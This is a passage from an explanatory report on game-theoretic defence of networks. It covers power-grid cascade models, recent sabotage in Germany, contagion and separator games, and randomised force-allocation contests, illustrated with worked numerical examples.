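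The most detailed study of this kind is Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*. It simulated power-flow cascades in the grids of the United States and southern Canada under 46 sets of operating conditions from 2008 to 2013. On average, well below 1% of lines were vulnerable to failing in a cascade under a given set of conditions. Large cascades were disproportionately likely to start near these lines. The vulnerable lines overlapped between conditions more than chance would predict, but few lines were vulnerable under all of them.

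Yang and colleagues found that the same disturbance could cause no damage under some conditions and a large cascade under others, so a plan based on one day's demand may miss nodes that matter in another season. Their model reproduced the distribution of cascade sizes in historical records. This is better evidence than most cascade models have, but a model can produce the right number of large blackouts and still be wrong about where they start.

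Damage from sabotage often stays local, as recent attacks in Germany illustrate. The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026) reports that an attack in January 2026 cut off 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in one part of Berlin, some for four days. Wehrmann's *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (2026) reports that another attack, in September, temporarily took 4.2 gigawatts of generation offline without causing a nationwide blackout.

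Martin Braun, who directs a German research institute for energy systems, told The Insider that operators run the transmission grid so that it stays within safe limits after losing any one significant component. Anyone using a model in which many single failures cause large cascades would need to explain why this safeguard does not work. Braun also said that the system would not collapse at any fixed amount of lost capacity, because the outcome depends on which elements fail, whether they fail together and how the grid is operating. A few contained attacks are therefore weak evidence about the worst possible attack, especially since the saboteurs may not have been trying to cause a cascade.

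DC flow ignores voltage, so it could not reproduce the rapid voltage rise in the Iberian blackout of 2025. Line overloads were also a poor guide to voltage problems. Tiwari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between overloads and an AC measure of voltage stability.

### How to decide which model is good enough

The useful test of a simple model for choosing nodes is how much damage its recommended defence would allow in a more realistic model. Researchers could take a grid with known line capacities and compute the best defence twice, once with shortest paths and once with DC flow. They would then let an attacker respond to each defence in an AC cascade model that includes voltage and the automatic systems that disconnect equipment. If the attacker did about the same damage against both defences, the path-based model would be good enough for choosing nodes, even if its damage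 estimates were wrong.

The five-consumer example shows why the comparison should include random defences. At α = 0.5, the path-based plan of always hardening node a loses five consumers under DC flow. Every other fixed plan with one more hardened node also loses five, so a test limited to fixed plans would show no extra loss from using the wrong model. Choosing at random which of the three relays to harden loses only 3.33 consumers on average, 1.67 fewer than the path-based plan. The comparison should also include ranking by traffic, because a more complicated game is worth solving only if it beats that ranking.

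The test would need to cover many operating conditions, and the realistic model would also need checking against real outages. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) uses utilities' outage records to model how failures spread, and suggests using the data to calibrate models of protection equipment. For the game, the records should show whether a model predicts which lines fail after a given disturbance, as well as how many. Deliberate attacks on several nodes at once are rare in such records, so a defender would still have to simulate the combinations that matter most.

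## What hardening a node does: surviving, stopping the spread, or only raising the odds

In the 2014 game, hardening protects a node only from a direct attack. In other settings, hardening has a stronger or weaker effect. Patching a computer against a piece of malware also protects the machines behind it, because a computer that cannot catch the malware cannot pass it on. A guarded site may withstand a small attack but fall to a large one. These differences affect which nodes to protect and whether to choose them at random.

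### Nodes that block the spread

The two-feeder network is a star around the hub h. Four of its arms are single consumers, and the other two each consist of a relay and a source. Suppose malware starts at the node the attacker chooses and takes over every node it can reach without passing through a hardened one. The table compares the worst single attack under this malware model with the worst single attack under the overload model.

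| Node hardened | Overload, α = 0.5: consumers cut off | Malware: nodes infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 |
| h | 4 | 2 |
| r1 or r2 | 4 | 7 |
| S1 or S2 | 4 | 8 |
| One consumer | 4 | 8 |

Hardening a single node never helps against overloads, but hardening the hub stops malware from spreading between the arms, so an infection can reach at most two nodes.

With a firebreak, the defender also has no reason to randomise. Unlike in the overload model, always hardening the hub is a minimax strategy. An attacker who chooses between the two relays with equal probability infects at least two nodes on average against any defence, so randomising the defence cannot do better. Ranking nodes by degree or betweenness also selects the hub.

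They differ again if the defender can harden two nodes. Every fixed plan still allows two nodes to be infected. Always hardening the hub and choosing the second node at random from the two relays and two sources reduces the expected loss to 1.25.

Nodes whose removal splits the network can matter even without contagion. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, study a game in which hardened nodes always survive and damage does not spread, but a connected group of survivors is worth more than the same nodes in separate pieces. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network, and hardening any one of them blocks it. They prove that the best fixed defence protects either every node or only nodes that are each needed to block some separator. When attacks are expensive and one hardened node can block every separator worth attacking, both players use fixed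 strategies even if they move simultaneously. If blocking them all takes more than one node, the defender may randomise.

Their smallest example is a star with a centre and three outer nodes, where a connected group's value is the square of its size. The intact star is worth 16, and the three outer nodes are worth only 3 without the centre. Hardening a node costs 3.5. If each attack costs 4, the defender should leave the centre unhardened, even though the attacker will then remove it and leave 3. With the centre hardened, the attacker would remove two outer nodes and leave a pair worth 4, or 0.5 after the cost of hardening. Hardening the centre becomes worthwhile when an attack costs between 5 and 13. Above 13, no attack is worthwhile, so the defender needs no protection.

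Ranking nodes by centrality can miss the right separator to harden. In another of their examples, node 1 has nine neighbours and node 2 has five. Node 1 also scores higher on betweenness and every other centrality measure they calculate, but the best defence hardens node 2.

### Uncertain spread and attackers who steer it

Contagion is rarely certain to spread. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) brought contagion into security games, using the example of an insurgency in which two sides compete for the support of local leaders. In the journal version, *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* (Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014), both players choose leaders to win over, and influence passes along each link with a given probability. Leaders who have taken a side never switch. The defender therefore protects nodes by spreading a rival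 influence that blocks the attacker's, rather than by hardening them in the usual sense.

Tsai and colleagues compute mixed strategies with the double-oracle algorithm. On a network modelled on a district of Afghanistan, their main method randomised over many more leaders when influence was unlikely to spread. Most of the attacker's gain then came from the leaders chosen at the start, so guessing those leaders mattered more than blocking a route.

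The two-feeder network shows the same pattern at the extremes of contagion. If malware never spreads, all nine nodes are equally good targets, so the defender does best to harden one node at random, each with probability 1/9. If malware always spreads, the defender does best to harden the hub every time. Stronger contagion therefore shifts the best strategy from randomising to always hardening the same node, provided that node separates most of the network.

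Contagion can also make good responses easier for the defender to find. If any given line is as likely to pass on the defender's influence as the attacker's, greedy selection is guaranteed to find a response at least 63% as good as the defender's best one. This guarantee doesn't hold in the overload game.

In *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014), the defender designs the network as well as protecting it. The attacker then decides where to send resources after they succeed in an attack. An earlier version, *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks*, reports that a star with all its defence at the hub is the best design in many circumstances. In this design, the attacker captures the undefended outer nodes and then combines its forces to attack the hub.

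This is a strong argument for protecting the highest-ranked node in a network built around that node, but most operators inherit a network with many important nodes and cannot redesign it as a star.

Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2018), in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, keep the network fixed and let the attacker steer the entire spread. The attacker sees the defence, chooses a first node and then captures others one at a time, always next to a node already captured. Capturing a node takes

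(number of neighbours + defence on the node) / number of captured neighbours.

The attacker divides by 1 for the first node. Hardening therefore only delays the attacker, who wants to capture as many nodes as possible before a deadline.

In this game, which nodes the defender should protect can depend on the attacker's deadline. For example, suppose the network is a star with a centre and four outer nodes, and the defender has 12 units of defence.

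| Time available to the attacker | Captured with all 12 units on the centre | Captured with 3 units on each outer node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 3 |

With 3 units of defence on each outer node, every first capture takes 4 units of time, so an attack shorter than that captures nothing. In a longer attack, the centre matters more because the attacker has to take it first or second to reach the other outer nodes. With all the defence on the centre, the attacker takes one outer node after 1 unit of time but needs another 16 units to take the centre.

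Solving the game on a general network is much harder. Waniek and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-complete even if the attacker knows the whole defence, so a defender cannot easily predict the response. They simulate 15 simple ways of distributing the defence and find that, in most cases, distributing it according to a centrality score works better than making all nodes equally hard to capture.

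The best score depends on the network, however. On networks of 1,000 nodes, favouring nodes with many neighbours worked best on random trees and on networks that grow by attaching new nodes to well-connected ones. On random networks of 80 nodes, favouring nodes with low closeness or low betweenness worked better. On the larger networks, favouring high betweenness produced both the best and the worst results, depending on how the attacker chose targets. Rankings are a reasonable choice in this game because the optimum is impractical to find, but the defender should test several on the actual network.

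### Moving resources after the attack

A defender who can respond after the attack can leave some decisions until then. *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2020) considers resources such as doctors and medical supplies, which neighbouring cities can send each other during an outbreak. The attack spreads from one node to all nodes within a given distance. Each node reached suffers damage unless it has enough resources after the transfers.

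In one example, every node starts with 2 units, and the attack reaches four nodes that need 4, 3, 2 and 2 units to hold. The first two fall unless other nodes can transfer units to them. The four nodes need 11 units and start with 8, so at least 3 must come from outside the affected area for all four to hold, which transfers make possible.

Moving a resource is less useful than sharing it, because the sender loses what the receiver gains. Suppose an attack on the centre of a five-node star reaches every node, and each node needs 1 unit of protection. One unit at the centre is enough if the centre can share it, as with a camera that watches several sites, but the network needs 5 units if the centre has to give its protection away.

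Finding the defender's best transfers after a known attack is NP-hard, and so is finding the best initial allocation when no transfers are possible. If the defender has twice the resources, a fast approximation keeps damage to at most twice the optimum. Bai and colleagues study only fixed allocations, because the distribution of medical resources is usually public. Their setting favours the best fixed plan, whereas transfers let the defender adjust the plan after an attack. A good reserve can reach many possible targets, even if it is not at the most important node.

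### When each node protects itself

On the internet, no single defender chooses which machines to protect. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) studies a game in which each node decides whether to buy immunity and which links to buy. An infection destroys the whole connected group of unprotected nodes that contains its target. A surviving node benefits more when it can reach more survivors.

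With n nodes, the total benefit is n² if every node survives and can reach every other. Doubez and colleagues prove that the loss from this ideal, including what nodes spend, grows only in proportion to n in any equilibrium with at least one link and one immune node. This holds whether the attacker chooses targets at random, infects as many nodes as possible, or minimises the survivors' total benefit. The loss also grows in proportion to n when there is no attacker, so self-interested nodes can build networks that withstand these attacks well.

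A specially designed attacker can reduce the total benefit to an amount proportional to n, far less than what remains under an attacker who tries to minimise that benefit. This is possible because nodes choose their links and immunity with the attacker's rule in mind. In one example, a node buys a link to a node that the attacker then destroys. The link changes which group is the best target and leaves the buyer in a connected group of 11 survivors instead of 2.

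The choice of links appears to matter for the good result. Dziubiński and Goyal also let nodes protect themselves, but on a fixed network, and find that the loss from leaving protection to them can be very large. A node that blocks a separator pays for the protection alone, although everyone benefits, and it may gain little unless other nodes block the remaining separators. A central defender with a fixed plan can avoid both problems.

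### When force decides the outcome

Hardening does not always work. In a contest, both players choose how much force to commit to each node, and the amounts determine who wins it. The 57-node game of Wu and colleagues uses a proportional rule, where a player's chance of winning a node equals its share of the force there. Under a stricter rule, the larger force always wins.

In a star with two hubs, linked to each other and to every outer node, the attacker has to take both hubs to disconnect the network. If hardening always works, protecting either hub is enough to prevent this.

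Under the proportional rule, the defender should protect both hubs. Dziubiński and Goyal find that both players split their force evenly between the two. If each player has 2 units, the attacker wins each hub half the time and both hubs a quarter of the time. If the defender put both units on one hub, the attacker could take the other with almost no force and disconnect the network about half the time. Neither player can do better than an even split, so neither gains by randomising.

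If the larger force always wins, no pair of fixed choices is stable. An attacker who knew the defence would either commit slightly more force or stay away, and if the attacker stayed away, the defender would cut back, as in the three-hub game with optional attacks.

Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, solve this game for networks in which the minimal cut sets do not overlap. A minimal cut set is a separator that no longer splits the network if any of its nodes survives. The attacker has to win every node in at least one such set. Disconnecting the network is worth v_A to the attacker, keeping it connected is worth v_D to the defender, and each unit of force costs 1. The defender's relative strength is

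s = v_D / (v_A × Σ_j 1/n_j),

where n_j is the number of nodes in cut set j. If s is at least 1, the attacker attacks with probability 1/s, and the defender's expected payoff is v_D(1 − 1/s). If s is below 1, the attacker always attacks, and the defender leaves the whole network unprotected with probability 1 − s.

In every equilibrium, the attacker targets at most one cut set, and the defender protects at most one node in each cut set. The table applies their solution to stars with one and two hubs, where v_A = 10 and v_D = 30. The last row assumes that the attacker can see the defence.

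| | One hub | Two hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's relative strength | 3 | 6 |
| Probability of an attack | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Defender's average force | 5 | 2.5 |
| Probability that the network splits | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Defender's payoff, random and hidden | 20 | 25 |
| Defender's payoff, best fixed and visible | 20 | 20 |

With one hub, the defender chooses between 0 and 10 units of defence uniformly at random. An attack with force x then succeeds with probability x/10, so its expected gain of x equals its cost. With two hubs, the defender tosses a coin to choose one and gives it between 0 and 5 units. The attacker doesn't know which hub is defended, so it has to send force to both.

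The gain from hiding the defence therefore comes from the second hub. A visible defence that deters every attack costs 10 whether the network has one hub or two, because the attacker has to beat the total force on the hubs. This does as well as the lottery when there is one hub, but the lottery raises the defender's payoff by 5 when there are two.

If the draw leaked, an attacker could beat the random defence at a profit nearly every time, because the defender's total force is almost always below 10.

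The best defence therefore depends on how much a small advantage in force matters. A player with a 10% advantage wins about 52% of the time under the proportional rule and every time under the stricter one. A more general formula gives the attacker a winning probability of a^m / (a^m + d^m), where a and d are the attacker's and defender's forces. It matches the proportional rule at m = 1 and approaches the stricter rule as m grows. Kovenock and Roberson note that a single contest has no equilibrium in fixed choices once m exceeds 2. A fixed, evenly spread defence works better when luck plays a large part, and random amounts work better when the larger force is more certain to win.

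People followed the theory only partly in an experiment Kovenock and Roberson describe, where the defender lost the network if any one node fell. When the larger force always won, attackers attacked a single random node more than 80% of the time, as predicted. Under the proportional rule, they should have attacked every node, but they did so less than 30% of the time and attacked only one almost 45% of the time.

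### Random amounts with a limited budget

In a General Lotto game, each player has a budget that limits average spending, so a single draw can exceed it. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, start from a known result for a system that fails if the attacker wins any one of its n nodes. The defender has an average budget of X, the attacker has Y, and the larger force wins each node. With r = nY/X, the defender's probability of success in equilibrium is

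1 − r/2 if r ≤ 1, and 1/(2r) if r > 1.

If the attacker knows the defence, the best fixed defence is to put X/n on every node. The attacker can then beat that amount at one node with probability almost r, or every time if r is above 1. The table compares the two defences when X = 10 and Y = 1.

| Nodes | r | Success with the best fixed defence | Success with random amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
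| 10 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 0% | 25% |

When r is at most 1, the defender draws one random level of protection, between zero and twice the average its budget allows per node, and applies it to every node. The attacker picks one node without knowing how much force it needs, so it sometimes sends too little and sometimes too much. This uncertainty halves the risk of failure compared with the fixed defence.

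The network in the 2026 paper links types of defence to types of attack, rather than linking physical sites. For example, suppose the attacker has average budgets of 3 for phishing and 1 for malware. The defender has 2 units of defence that work only against phishing, and 6 flexible units that are fully effective against malware and 80% effective against phishing. If all the flexible units go to malware, the defender succeeds 30% of the time. Moving about half of them to phishing raises this to 49%.

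Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove an exact formula for two attack types when one defensive resource is specialised and the other is flexible. For more types, they give upper and lower bounds, which were almost identical in a test with five types. The defender still gains from randomising the total amount, but the best division of each resource among attack types is fixed.
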